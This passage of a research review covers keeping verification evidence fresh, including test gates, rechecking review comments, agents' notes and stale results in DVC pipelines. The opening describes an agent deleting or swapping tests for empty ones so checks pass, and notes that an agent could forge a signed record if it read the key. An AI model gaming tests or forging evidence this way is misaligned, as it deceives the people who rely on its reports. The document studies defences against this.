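In the scenario with the deleted test, the script replaced the test that would have caught the defect with a placeholder. It then ran a real test command, which passed, and a careless reviewer accepted the result. The gate still blocked the change because the number of tests had dropped and no person had approved the drop. It would also stop somebody from deleting the shop's 12 refund tests and reporting 200 passes out of 200.

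But counting tests would not catch an agent that replaced the 12 refund tests with 12 empty ones, because the count would still be 212. Tiwari and colleagues suggest recording the identity of each test, which would reveal the swap if the new tests had different names. If the agent kept the old names, the swap would go unnoticed unless a reviewer read the tests.

The people who designed the checks also wrote the scenarios, so the results show only that the gate stops the tricks they thought of. They recommend that outsiders try to defeat it, and they warn that an agent could forge the whole record if it could read the signing key.

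The experiments involved no AI models, so they don't show how often real agents try these tricks, or whether agents do better work with Assay. Tiwari and colleagues have planned a study of this on a benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark's leaked answers would matter less in this study than in a ranking of models, because the study would compare agents with and without Assay.

### Missing imports and large modules

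Assay depends on a correct import graph. To build the graph, Assay reads Python files with Python's own parser and uses text patterns to find imports in other languages. Both methods can miss modules whose names a program computes at runtime. If the graph lacks a real dependency, the claim's cone is too small, and the claim can look fresh after the missing module changes. Tiwari and colleagues consider the text patterns the largest weakness of their method, but they did not measure how many imports Assay misses.

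Research on test selection gives some idea of the risk. *An Extensive Study of Static Regression Test Selection in Modern Software Evolution* (Legunsen, Hariri and colleagues, 2016) tested selection methods on 985 versions of 22 Java projects. One method read the code and selected every test that could reach a changed class (a unit of code that usually has its own file). Another recorded which classes each test used during an earlier run. The two saved similar amounts of time, but the first sometimes missed affected tests. One cause was reflection, a Java feature that lets a program look up code by name while it runs. *Efficient Incremental Code Coverage Analysis for Regression Test Suites* (2024) also describes recording dependencies during a run as usually safer, though reading the code can be faster.

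In *Names Are All You Need*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2026) built a test set of 500 commits from 10 Python projects. They identified the tests each commit affected by adding probes to the changed functions and running every test file. BabelRTS, a tool that finds imports between files with text patterns, selected all the affected test files for only 76.6% of the commits. The figure fell to 14% for Matplotlib, because BabelRTS looked for the source code in the wrong folder. It was 48% for Pylint, which loads plugins while it runs. These results show how much a few missing links between files can matter, but they don't estimate Assay's error rate, because Assay parses Python properly.

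Wang and colleagues added the missing links in a version that followed all imports between files. It selected every affected test but could skip only 7.42% of test files. When a Python program imports one file, Python also runs the start-up files of the packages that contain it, and those often import many more files. As a result, the average test file imported 83.27% of the project's source files. In such a project, a complete cone at the level of files or directories would cover almost the whole repository and save little work.

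Wang and colleagues' tool, NameRTS, tracks functions, classes and shared variables instead. If a test uses the name "total", NameRTS first counts every visible function called "total" as a possible dependency, then follows the names those functions use. This can quickly pull in most of a project, so for the names that pull in the most code, NameRTS keeps only the functions that the test called in an earlier run. It skipped 69.9% of test files and missed an affected test in only 2 of the 500 commits. In one of these, an outside library called a function in the project, and NameRTS doesn't analyse outside libraries.

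Assay's use of whole directories as modules has a drawback too, because when one file changes, claims about everything that uses the directory go stale. Vasic, Parvez and colleagues (2017), in *File-Level vs. Module-Level Regression Test Selection for .NET*, measured a similar problem at Microsoft, where the build system already skipped the tests of modules whose dependencies hadn't changed. On one project, tracking individual files cut the remaining testing time by 65.26%.

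Smaller units don't always help, however. In the Java study, Legunsen and colleagues also tried tracking single methods (the functions inside a class). This took so much analysis that it saved no time overall, and it missed affected tests more often than tracking classes did. Tracking large modules is at least safe, since it causes extra checks but doesn't hide stale claims.

### Dependencies and evidence beyond the source code

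Assay's cones contain only files in the shop's repository, so Monday's claim would stay fresh even if the installed libraries or the payment provider's server changed. Tiwari and colleagues propose extending the method to lock files, for example by tying the claim "no known vulnerabilities" to the lock file's hash. This would detect a new package version but not a newly published flaw in the current one.

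Hashes are also a poor guide when the component that changes is an AI model. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (2026) reports on 48 updates to trained components in larger systems. Each update changed only the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and not the training code. A test selector that compared source code therefore selected no tests, and half of its decisions to accept the update were unsafe. A selector that compared weight files selected every test, because each update changed the file's hash. Neither selector could distinguish an update that changed the system's behaviour from one that made no practical difference.

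The same experiment used a quality score for the updated component to decide which systems to retest. This took half as much testing as retesting everything and gave the right decision for 81.2% of the updates, compared with 75% for full retesting. With only 48 updates, that difference could be due to chance.

Some conclusions need several claims together. In Goswami's example, concluding that software never carries out an invalid action requires evidence both that it recognises invalid proposals and that this decision controls what it submits. Goswami tested a method that treated such joint requirements as alternatives on a benchmark of computer-generated cases, and it chose insufficient evidence in 135 of 267 cases. Assay's gate can require several fresh claims before a merge, but it doesn't model how they combine to support a conclusion. Doyle's stored justifications did, because a belief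 could rest on several others at once.

Even complete tracking would not make a weak check stronger. Alenezi warns that a correct rule for rechecking can consistently preserve the result of an inadequate check. For example, if the flaky payment test happened to pass on Monday, Assay will treat that pass as current evidence until somebody edits code in the cone.

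## Rechecking old review findings and agents' notes

Assay can detect that a test run has gone stale because the record contains both the command and the code it covers, but a review comment usually includes neither. A reviewer writes that a function accepts bad input, a programmer changes something, and one of them marks the comment as resolved. The project then has a claim that the defect is gone, but no command anyone can rerun to check it.

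GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, can review code changes. Since August, according to GitHub (2026), a person who closes one of Copilot's comments can give "Addressed", "Won't fix" or "Incorrect" as the reason. Choosing "Addressed" records that person's opinion without running a test.

Researchers nevertheless use closed comments to measure how useful AI reviewers are. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) compares how often developers resolved 54,791 comments by five coding agents in 342 Python projects. Alenezi objects that such rates describe what developers and tools did with the comments and may differ from the share of defects that went away.

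### How REVAL follows a defect

Alenezi's system, REVAL, treats a review comment as an obligation that the code can meet in one version and break in a later one. The main example is parse_quantity, the order-quantity function described earlier. It should reject zero and all negative numbers, but it accepted the reviewer's example, "-3". The table compares three ways of judging whether the defect remains in each version.

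| Version | What changed | True state | Have the commented lines changed? | Does the reviewer's example pass? | Do three checks pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r0 | Nothing yet | Present | "Present" | "Present" | "Present" |
| r1 | Formatting only | Present | "Fixed" | "Present" | "Present" |
| r2 | The function rejects negative numbers but accepts zero | Present | "Fixed" | "Fixed" | "Present" |
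| r3 | A helper function now rejects zero too | Fixed | "Fixed" | "Fixed" | "Fixed" |
| r4 | Somebody edits the helper, which accepts zero again | Present | "Fixed" | "Fixed" | "Present" |

The three checks use the inputs "-3", "0" and "7". The 7 is there because a function that rejected every number would pass the other two checks.

Alenezi calls each such check a witness. While the witnesses run, REVAL records which functions they execute and which constants those functions read. These items make up the footprint, and REVAL stores their text. The evidence is valid until any of that text changes. It is then stale, and REVAL runs the witnesses again. At r3 the helper joins the footprint because the witnesses used it, so the edit at r4 triggers a new run even though parse_quantity itself has not changed.

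The footprint also includes a list of the names defined in each file. Suppose somebody adds a function called "int" to the file that contains parse_quantity. Python would then use it instead of the built-in function that converts text to a number, so parse_quantity could behave differently even though no existing line had changed. REVAL detects the new name and checks again.

If somebody renames `parse_quantity`, the defect's status becomes undetermined. REVAL then tries to check it again at every new version, because somebody might restore the function by adding a new definition without changing anything in the old footprint.

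Alenezi proves that while the evidence is valid, running the same witnesses again would give the same results, and therefore the same verdict. The proof needs two assumptions:

- Each witness is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same result on the same code.
- The footprint is complete, meaning that any two versions with the same text in the footprint give the same results.

Given these assumptions, the proof is short. Valid evidence means the text in the footprint hasn't changed, so, by completeness, the results haven't changed either. But ordinary projects often break the assumptions. The shop's flaky payment test isn't deterministic, and a witness that reads the clock or contacts a server depends on things outside the footprint. For such cases, Alenezi recommends tracking whole files or checking again at every version.

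### Results on 441 defects

To test REVAL, Alenezi wrote 12 small Python programs, each with a defect and a review comment. One program crashed when it tried to average an empty list. Another displayed a visitor's name on a greeting page without removing any code the name contained. Each program had six or seven hidden checks that tested whether the defect was gone.

Thirteen edit scripts then produced artificial project histories. One script repaired the defect and later broke the helper function, while another only changed the formatting. Twelve of the scripts applied to all 12 programs and one to only three. Alenezi ran each combination three times with unrelated edits in different places, which gave 441 defects (3 × (12 × 12 + 3)) and 1,284 later versions to judge. The defect was present in 631 of these versions, fixed in 561 and undetermined in 92. In 155 versions, it had come back after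 a complete repair.

| Method | Present defects wrongly called fixed | Returned defects caught | Checks run per defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call it fixed once the commented lines change | 72.9% | 5% | 0 |
| Run three witnesses, stop after the first success | 30% | 0% | 3.51 |
| Run three witnesses at every version | 11% | 80.4% | 8.73 |
| REVAL with three witnesses | 11% | 80.4% | 5.73 |

The 72.9% figure depends heavily on which edits Alenezi chose. The changed-lines rule was wrong about all 194 versions in which only the formatting had changed. Without those, its error rate would have been about 61% (266 of 437). The rule also made the opposite mistake in 41 versions, where a good repair had added new lines around the old ones. It never reopens a comment, and Alenezi did not intend it to copy GitHub's procedure. The experiment shows how such a rule fails, but it doesn't measure how often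 real projects make these mistakes.

Alenezi repeated the comparison with five random choices of witnesses. In all 6,420 cases, REVAL gave the same verdict as checking every version, with 34% fewer checks. But each check took only about 0.044 milliseconds, and recording the footprint took so much longer that REVAL was 3.3 times slower overall. Alenezi estimates REVAL would save time if a check took more than about 0.42 milliseconds. Nearly all real test suites take longer than that, but the experiment did not include any.

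### Faithful rechecking and adequate checks

REVAL also matched full rechecking when its only witness was the reviewer's example, but then both methods marked as fixed 37% of the defects that were still present. With five witnesses, the error rate fell to 2.6% because the added witnesses covered more of each defect. Checking more often wouldn't have removed these errors, because the same witnesses would have passed again.

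These witnesses came from the same hidden checks that determined the right answer, but in a real project somebody would have to write them from the comment. To test this, Alenezi had one AI agent write three witnesses per comment from only the comment and the original code, while a second agent independently wrote the checks that determined the right answer. With these witnesses, REVAL wrongly marked 13% of the defects that were present as fixed and caught 88.3% of those that returned.

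The second agent's checks gave different results from the original hidden checks on 92 of the 1,284 versions, mostly because the comments were ambiguous. For example, one comment required an email address to have a "dotted domain" without specifying whether a dot at the end was allowed. Alenezi suggests that reviewers confirm or edit the witnesses an assistant drafts, but has not tested this. The two agents came from the same model family, so they may have overlooked the same cases.

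In a larger experiment on real code, an agent's report that its own tests passed was almost no evidence that it had done what the request asked. For *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten recent models carry out 280 sequences of 20 changes, one change after another, and graded each change with hidden tests. The sequences came from the histories of 140 Python projects. The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions. When the agent's last run had passed, 8.3% of submissions failed the hidden tests for that change, compared with 8.6% of all submissions.

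The value of REVAL's extra checks also depends on how often repaired code breaks again. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, a later change broke a previously passing test in 23% to 43% of the 20-change sequences, depending on the model. In most cases, the agent broke something it had built itself. For example, before redesigning a feature, GPT-5.6 searched the project's history to see whether anything relied on the old design. It found that the feature was new in the latest commit and concluded that it was free to change the feature. GPT-5.6 had made that commit itself in an earlier conversation it could no longer see, and the redesign broke two of the feature's tests. If the project had kept a claim about the feature with its footprint, the edit would have triggered a recheck.

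Failing tests also tend to keep failing. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, gave agents 100 sequences of three tasks from 50 Python projects. When agents continued from their own earlier changes, two thirds of the starting versions already failed some test from an earlier task. Agents finished only 1.9% of the tasks that began with such a failure with all the tests so far passing. Some of these tests had never passed, so the two-thirds figure includes incomplete work as well as defects that came back.

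Neither study followed review comments, so it is still unknown how many defects return after a reviewer correctly closes the comment about them. Alenezi has published a plan to measure this in real projects, and accepts that rechecking closed comments may not be worthwhile if defects very rarely return.

### Notes about a single value

Agents also leave notes about what they have verified, and Hsu and colleagues designed EA-Graph to detect when these notes go stale. They consider a team that reproduces the behaviour of somebody else's program, the reference, in its own code. When a new version of the reference comes out, the team needs to know which old notes still hold.

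In the EA-Graph example, one file contains a table with a base rate of 0.10 and a VIP rate of 0.80. One note records that the team's code gives the right price for ordinary customers, and another records the same for VIPs. EA-Graph ties each note to its own entry in the table by storing a hash of that entry. Programs often refer to a value through several other names, so EA-Graph follows these names to where the value is defined. If it hashed only the last name in the chain, it would miss a change to the value.

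Suppose the new reference keeps the base rate but omits the VIP rate. EA-Graph marks the note on ordinary customers as unaffected. If the base rate had changed to 0.12, that note would be affected, and somebody would have to recheck the price. The VIP note is unprovable because nobody on the team can find out the new rate. The team's code keeps using 0.80 in the meantime. Hsu and colleagues record separately whether a claim can still be proved and whether to keep the code it describes, so that an agent doesn't delete working code just because its evidence has expired.

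EA-Graph grades the strength of evidence as proven, partial or unknown. A connection that a language model suggests counts as partial until a program or direct observation confirms it. A conclusion based on several facts gets the grade of the weakest. If any of those facts is stale, EA-Graph is designed to withhold the conclusion, however strong the original evidence was. The experiment used only proven facts, so it did not test the lower grades.

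### Forty-two sessions in invented projects

Hsu and colleagues tested EA-Graph in seven invented projects because nobody has a complete list of which behaviours depend on which values in a real project, and a model may have memorised the code. Version history can also reveal the answer. In an early round, the model compared the new reference with the previous commit in 19 of 24 sessions, and memory made no difference. The final experiment therefore supplied no earlier version of the reference.

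Each world had 96 behaviours across 12 modules. The agent could read the Python reference but couldn't run it, and had to maintain a TypeScript copy. The new reference changed about 18 values, swapped two steps in one behaviour and omitted three definitions. The agent had to label every behaviour as unaffected, affected or unprovable, and update the copy as far as it could.

The researchers compared agents that had EA-Graph's records, agents that had a file of prose notes listing what somebody had checked and where, and agents that had no record. Both kinds of record covered all 96 behaviours and were correct before the update. Claude Haiku 4.5 and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5 each worked once in each of the seven worlds under each of the three conditions, for 42 sessions in total.

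The score, F1, combines two measures. Precision is the share of behaviours the agent flagged as affected or unprovable that really were one or the other, and recall is the share of all such behaviours that it flagged:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Memory | Median F1, Haiku 4.5 | Median F1, Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| EA-Graph's records | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Prose notes | 0.270 | 0.971 |
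| No record | 0.286 | 1.000 |

About 17 behaviours in each world belonged on the list, so an agent that flagged all 96 would have scored about 0.30. Haiku typically scored slightly lower than that with prose notes or no record. In all seven worlds, it scored higher with EA-Graph than with either alternative. If the type of record made no difference, all seven results would go in the same direction only 1.6% of the time (2/2⁷).

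Sonnet got a perfect score in every world with EA-Graph, but also in three worlds with prose notes and four with no record. It scored higher with EA-Graph in the remaining worlds, but there were too few of these to rule out chance. Without EA-Graph, Sonnet often worked out what had changed by comparing the new reference with the team's copy, which still contained the old values. Stronger models may therefore gain less from such records, although comparing the two was unusually easy here because the worlds were small and stored their values in a simple form.

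Haiku's advantage came mainly from the stored hashes. In 13 of the 14 sessions with EA-Graph, the agent reported exactly the list the store produced. In the other session, the store's list was also correct, but Haiku's reasoning led it to drop most of the list and report only 4 of 18 behaviours. All 4 were correct, so precision was 1, but recall was 0.222 and F1 was 0.364. The store's list was reliable because the researchers had supplied every dependency. If the records had been incomplete, an agent that copied the list would have copied the omissions too.

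F1 counts "affected" and "unprovable" as the same answer, so an agent can get a perfect score without being able to tell them apart. The agent never invented a value for a withheld definition in any session, whichever memory it had, so the experiment doesn't show that EA-Graph prevents invented values.

Agents sometimes identified stale claims but still failed to update the code correctly. One Haiku session found all 17 affected or unprovable behaviours, then regenerated the whole data file and changed the order of an operation. The copy had passed 520 of 576 hidden checks before these edits and passed none afterwards. In a typical session with EA-Graph, Haiku repaired 10% of the failures it could have repaired, while Sonnet typically repaired 77% to 85%, whichever kind of memory it used.

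### Files or single entries

If EA-Graph had tracked whole files, it would have flagged about 88 of the 96 behaviours in each world instead of 17, and about 71 of those warnings would have been false alarms. The new reference changed values in many files, and each file contained values for many behaviours. A behaviour that used an unchanged value would still have been flagged because something else in the same file had changed.

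Agents can make the same mistake if the task is unclear. When the researchers first asked which behaviours were affected by "something they depend on", the agents counted every change in a file as relevant. The researchers then told them to consider only the specific values and logic that each behaviour used. The median score with EA-Graph rose from 0.67 to 1.000, although the model and records stayed the same.

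The imprecision of whole-file tracking matters less when the checks take little time or compute. In Alenezi's experiment, whole-file tracking gave the same verdicts as REVAL, but it reran the checks after 58.5% of versions with only unrelated edits, compared with 5.0% for REVAL. Those false alarms led to only a few extra test runs. In EA-Graph's worlds, whole-file tracking would have required an agent or a person to read the code for 71 unaffected behaviours. Tracking single entries is therefore most useful for claims that somebody has to judge by reading.

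Tracking small units can also miss changes. When Alenezi tracked functions but ignored constants, the system missed every case in which a changed constant had brought a defect back. *MemTrace* (2026) instead ties a coding agent's notes to whole files, which avoids this problem as long as the constant is in a tracked file. In one of its cases, an edit to a single test file invalidated 15 pieces of evidence.

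### When the agent has to decide what to check

Copilot stores facts about a project, such as "the version number must match in these three files". Each fact comes with the locations of the code that supports it, and Copilot is instructed to read those lines before using the fact (GitHub, 2026). GitHub tested this by planting false facts with misleading locations, and the agents found the contradictions in every test. Copilot also deletes facts that go unused for 28 days, according to GitHub's documentation.

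These records contain a location, but not a hash of the content there. The location is enough for a rule about version numbers, because the agent can read the three files and see whether they match. It is less useful for a note that "the fee calculation was checked against the provider's table". An agent that finds a fee of 1.9% at the cited location can't tell that it was 1.4% when somebody checked it. EA-Graph would detect the change by comparing hashes.

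Copilot's approach also depends on the agent reading the cited lines. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested what happens when agents can check only some of their notes. Six models inherited six notes about a business and could look up the sources of two before making a decision. One note was a warning that a discount had driven customers away and must not be used again. In some runs, a newer record had withdrawn the warning, but the agent would see that record only if it looked up the note's source.

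The models looked up this note in only 20.1% of cases, compared with 66.9% when Nakayashiki removed the warning from it. Where the warning was out of date, the models followed it anyway in 116 of 150 decisions. When Nakayashiki used one of their two lookups on this note for them, decisions that matched the newer record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. The models could use the correction once they saw it, but they usually didn't look up a note that sounded settled.

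In a related test, Nakayashiki told the models to prioritize notes that restrict a possible action, without naming the stale one. They then did about as well as when the experimenter chose what to look up. Showing them the date of each note's newest source did not clearly change what they checked. The stale note in this test was a restriction, so the instruction might not help with other kinds of stale notes. EA-Graph avoids having to choose which notes to check by comparing the hashes for every note, so the agent can use its limited time on the claims whose evidence has changed.

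*ClaimGarden* applies the same idea to AI systems that do scientific research. It links each claim to particular versions of databases, papers, analyses or laboratory results, and rechecks the claim when one of them is updated. In a demonstration with protein structures, it narrowed a claim about how many structures were known after new data arrived, and blocked a claim that presented a computer prediction as an experimental result. *ClaimGarden* records who or what judged each claim, on which evidence and under which rules, but doesn't certify that the claim is true.

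## Dependencies that nobody declared

EA-Graph's records were complete because the researchers had invented the projects. In a real project, a person or a program has to list the dependencies and may miss one. If the missing dependency changes, all the hashes in the record still match, even though the project no longer performs the computation that produced the stored result.

Suppose the online shop trains a model to predict which parcels will arrive late. It runs the data cleaning, training and evaluation stages with DVC (Data Version Control), a tool that stores hashes of each stage's declared dependencies and reruns a stage only if its command, settings or dependencies have changed. The shop has declared the trained model and the test data as dependencies of the evaluation stage. The evaluation script also imports an undeclared file, which counts a parcel as late if it arrives more than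 one day after the promised date. On Tuesday, somebody changes this to two days. DVC detects no change in the model or test data, so it skips the evaluation and keeps Monday's accuracy score, which uses the old definition of late.

When DVC skips a stage, it prints "didn't change, skipping", according to its *Running pipelines* page. The shop would see this message on Tuesday, even though the code behind the score had changed. DVC advises that a stage's code should read only what the stage declares, but it doesn't enforce this and requires only that a stage have a command. The documentation for Kedro, a framework for data pipelines, includes a sample DVC configuration that declares only data files, then explains separately how to add code files. Someone who copies only the sample gets a pipeline that ignores edits to its code.

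Build systems have the same weakness. *Nix* (2026) describes a C program whose main file includes another file, helper.h. The build tool make doesn't analyse source code, so if nobody lists helper.h as a dependency, an edit to it leaves the old compiled program in place. A new compiler or system library can have the same effect. *Efficiently Reproducing Distributed Workflows in Notebook-based Systems* (2026) gives the example of a command that runs a script on data files when only the data files are declared as dependencies.

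A dependency list can also include unnecessary entries. *Detecting Build Dependency Errors in Incremental Builds* (2024) calls these redundant dependencies, and they cause only extra work. Sérié (2026), in *OxyMake*, considers a missing entry more dangerous because the resulting error is silent.

### When reuse gives the same decision as rerunning

*Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (Mukhopadhyay and Nalla, 2026) distinguishes a check's declared dependencies from its true ones. For a check k, D(k) is the set of dependencies listed in the record. D\*(k) is the smallest set of inputs whose values can change the result, including code, data, settings and environment. The declaration is sound if the record lists every true dependency, or D\*(k) ⊆ D(k).

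They prove that reusing stored results leads to the same release decision as rerunning every required check if four conditions hold:

1. The declaration of every required check is sound.
2. The system identifies every declared dependency by its content hash, or compares versions under an explicit rule for what counts as equivalent.
3. Each check always gives the same result on the same inputs, or both approaches apply the same statistical rule.
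4. The release gate accepts only valid evidence, which among other things must match the current hashes of the declared dependencies.

The proof resembles Alenezi's for REVAL. Checks without valid evidence run under either approach. The other checks have complete declarations and unchanged declared inputs, so rerunning them would reproduce the stored results.

The statistical option in the third condition is weaker than it looks, because under its rule of at most two failures in 20 runs, the shop would still reject the flaky payment test about one time in 13 on unchanged code. Using the same rule makes the two approaches equally strict, but their decisions can still differ by chance.

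If the first condition fails, the other three can't make up for it. In one of Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's test scenarios, someone changes the definition of the groups that a fairness test compares, but the test's declaration doesn't mention that definition. The stored result still passes every check on its signature, age and hashes, so their gate allows the release.

### Replaying 714 pipelines

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla studied public projects that use DVC to measure how often declarations are incomplete. From 3,524 candidates, they kept 714 that had at least two stages, Python code they could analyse and at least ten usable commits. They treated each stage as a check and its output as the evidence. They compared each of 38,083 commits with the version just before it, using a program that imitated DVC's rule to work out which stages DVC would have rerun. They did not run the pipelines.

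They also needed to estimate each stage's true dependencies. Their program started with the script named in the stage's command and followed imports from file to file within the project. It added any configuration file whose name appeared in this code. Edits to comments or formatting didn't count as changes, and a changed setting counted only if the stage's code mentioned that setting by name. They counted a reuse as stale whenever a rule kept a stage's result even though one of these estimated dependencies had changed.

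They compared five rules for deciding what to rerun.

| Rule | What triggers a rerun | Stage runs avoided | Commits with stale reuse | Same, counting environment files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Every commit | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Declared | A change to a declared dependency | 83.4% | 3.3% | 13.2% |
| Declared and imports | The same, or a change to imported code | 81.6% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Declared, imports and environment | The same, or a change to an environment file | 73.8% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
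| Fail-closed | A change to a declared dependency; all stages rerun if no stage declares a changed code, settings or environment file | 45.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

DVC's own rule saved a lot of work, but about one commit in 30 led to a stale reuse. These cases were concentrated in 218 of the pipelines (31%), and the median pipeline had none. Undeclared code caused 88% of the stale reuses, and configuration files caused the rest.

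The 3.3% figure counts a stage only at the commit where its undeclared input changes. The old result stays until a declared input also changes, and under DVC's rule 71% of commits reran nothing. The share of versions that had a stale result was therefore probably higher than 3.3%.

Incomplete declarations were much more common than stale reuse. In the latest version of each project, 54% of the 3,969 stages that ran Python scripts had at least one undeclared code dependency, and 6% of stages didn't declare their own script. Most of these gaps are usually harmless, because the undeclared file rarely changes unless a declared one does too.

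Adding imported code removed most of the stale reuse and only slightly raised the share of stages that had to run, from 16.6% to 18.4%. However, the comparison favours this rule because the researchers used the same import analysis to build the reference list. Configuration files were the only items on the list that the rule could miss, and any import the analysis overlooked would be missing from both the rule and the list. Tiwari and colleagues' test of Assay had the same limitation.

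The fail-closed rule needs no import analysis, but it ran about three times as many stages for the same amount of stale reuse. It can still miss a file that one stage declares and another uses without declaring it.

Environment files, such as package lists and Dockerfiles, changed in 12% of commits. The 13.2% figure assumes that each of these changes affected every Python stage, which is probably too pessimistic. But the replay could detect only edits to these files, and installed packages can change even when the files don't.

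### How much the stale results mattered

Reused results were most often stale in the stages that measure a model's quality. The researchers classified stages by their names and commands, and found that 4.9% of reused evaluation results were stale, compared with 2.8% for training and 2.0% for data preparation. Evaluation made up 15% of the stages in the replay and 29% of the stale reuses. Among stages that formally record metrics or plots in DVC, stale reuse occurred in 0.9% of commits.

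Mukhopadhyay and Nalla then examined 40 randomly chosen commits with stale reuse and confirmed an undeclared dependency in 36. In 14 of those 36, the change plausibly altered the output. One project had rewritten the system prompt of the agents it was benchmarking, and another had turned a text-cleaning step back on. In the other 22, the changes were harmless, such as new helper functions or extra logging. The remaining four commits were false alarms from the analysis, all involving a script that contained the name of a metrics file but never read it.

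If 14 out of 40 is typical of flagged cases, about 1.2% of all commits reused a result that the change had plausibly altered. Because the audit was small, the figure could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 1.7%. The audit covers only cases that the analysis flagged, so it doesn't show how many the analysis missed. Like Assay's, the analysis misses names that a program computes while running. It also misses data stored outside the project. The researchers therefore treat their stale-reuse rates as lower bounds.

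Running the old and new code would be a more direct test than reading it. The researchers found 124 stale reuses that looked reproducible on an isolated computer, and sampled 40. They ran each stage twice on the old version and once on the new one. The two runs on the old version had to agree, since otherwise a different output from the new version could be due to chance.

Only three cases completed all three runs and gave the same result in the two earlier ones. The output changed in one of these, a pipeline that predicts which customers will leave. A commit had added 13 features to an undeclared settings file, which changed the table used for training. In a fourth case, the new version of the stage crashed, so reuse would have kept a result from code that no longer ran. Four other cases gave different results in the two earlier runs. The remaining 32 failed for reasons such as missing files,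 missing packages or errors in the code. Three usable results are too few to show how often stale reuse changes an output, but the failures show that these pipelines needed much that their repositories didn't provide.

Many public projects are coursework or personal experiments, so they may also differ from projects in industry. The rate of stale reuse stayed between 3.0% and 4.8% when the researchers looked only at larger, more active or more popular projects. But only 22 projects had five or more stars on GitHub, and companies might declare their dependencies more carefully or less carefully than public projects do.

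### Property values in Cook County

One of the affected pipelines belongs to the Cook County Assessor's Office in Illinois, which uses predictive models to help set the assessed values of homes. Those values affect the owners' property taxes. According to the project's README, copied by Ecosyste.ms, the residential model estimates what every home would have sold for in the previous year, based on the prices of similar and nearby homes that sold. A later stage evaluates the estimates, partly with statistics based on the ratio of each estimate to the actual sale price. These statistics measure whether assessments are uniform and whether cheap and expensive homes are assessed at similar shares of their value.

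Before calculating the ratios, the evaluation script capped the estimates at 1 using pmin, a function in the programming language R that returns the smaller of two values. Suppose two homes sold for $200,000 and $400,000 and the model estimated $190,000 and $380,000. Both ratios of estimate to price should be 0.95. With the cap, they become 1/200,000 and 1/400,000, and the cheaper home appears to be assessed at twice the rate of the expensive one.

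On 24 January 2024, a commit titled "Boot 0 or sub-0 values from ratio ..." replaced pmin with pmax, which returns the larger value. The code now raised estimates below 1 to 1 and left the rest unchanged. This one-line edit affected the fairness statistics for every area and type of property.

The pipeline's configuration declared data, settings and outputs for each stage, but not the R scripts. According to the README, users run the pipeline with "dvc repro", and DVC skips stages whose settings and input data haven't changed. After the January edit, this command would have kept the evaluation that used pmin, and a gate that compared declared dependencies would have accepted it.

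In August 2024, the maintainers added each stage's script to its declared dependencies. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla found stale reuse in 83 of the 264 commits before this change (31%), including 50 stale reuses of the evaluation stage. They found none in the 141 commits after it. The maintainers made the same fix that the analysis would recommend, which supports its diagnosis. However, the analysis follows imports only in Python, so it would have missed any other R code that the scripts load.

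The replay shows what the standard command would have done. Staff could also force a stage to rerun or start the scripts by hand, so it is unclear whether anyone relied on an outdated evaluation.

### Rerunning a random sample

A team can look for missing dependencies by rerunning some of the checks it would otherwise skip and comparing the new results with the stored ones. Suppose it reruns each reused check with probability ρ, independently for each release. A gap that makes the stored result wrong escapes notice in one release with probability 1 − ρ. The probability that it escapes in all of n releases is:

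P(unseen) = (1 − ρ)ⁿ

If the team reruns 10% of reused checks, it has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of missing a gap that affects ten releases. The gap has to affect 29 releases before that chance falls below 5%. Even when the team finds the gap, it may already have relied on wrong results in earlier releases.

The formula holds only if every rerun of an affected check reveals the problem. If a rerun reveals it with probability q, the chance of missing it becomes (1 − ρq)ⁿ. Of the audited changes, 35% plausibly altered the output. If q is also 0.35, a gap goes unnoticed through ten releases about 70% of the time. Flaky checks also cause false alarms.

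Mukhopadhyay and Nalla simulated this kind of sampling on the history of the 714 pipelines. With 10% sampling, declaring each missing dependency once it was found reduced the number of commits with stale reuse by only 22%, even if every rerun of a stale stage revealed the problem. With q = 0.35, the reduction was 12%. Each discovery added only one missing entry to a list, while developers kept adding new files without declaring them. In more than half of the affected projects, sampling never revealed a gap.

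Treating the first discovery as a sign that the whole list was unreliable worked better. Switching the project to automatic import tracking at that point reduced stale-reuse commits by 55%, or 41% with q = 0.35. Tracking imports from the beginning reduced them by 87%.

The simulation understates the value of sampling because it counted only changes to items on the reference list, which import tracking is well suited to catch. A real rerun compares outputs, so it can also reveal changes to a package, an outside database or a file whose name the program computes. A team that tracks imports therefore still has a reason to rerun a sample.

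### Recording what a job reads

A tool can find a job's dependencies by watching it run and recording the files it opens, instead of asking people to list them or inferring them from code. *Build Scripts with Perfect Dependencies* (Spall, Mitchell and Tobin-Hochstadt, 2020) describes Rattle, a build system that works this way. The user writes the commands in order without declaring any dependencies. Rattle records which files each command reads and writes, stores their hashes, and skips the command next time if all the hashes match.

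One recorded run is enough even if a program reads different files in different circumstances. If the program always behaves the same way on the same inputs, and everything it read last time is unchanged, it will open the same files again. If one of those files has changed, Rattle reruns the command and makes a new record.

Spall and colleagues compared Rattle with make on 35 versions of the text editor Vim. In one version, a programmer had changed a file that all the compiled parts included indirectly. Nobody had declared the file as a dependency, so make did not rebuild those parts, but Rattle did. The omission seems to have caused no problem that time, but a later change to the same file could have produced a faulty program.

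*LaForge* (Curtsinger and Barowy, 2021) describes a tool of the same name that records more detail by monitoring the requests programs make to the operating system. The tool detects changes to compilers and system libraries. It also records directory contents and failed searches for files, so it can detect when somebody adds a file that the program would now use.

Such monitoring slows the work down. Rattle made a small build take 7% longer on Linux and 46% longer on Windows, and LaForge added a median of 16.1% to the time of full builds of 14 programs. These figures come from compiling software, and the slowdown for training or evaluating a model could be quite different.

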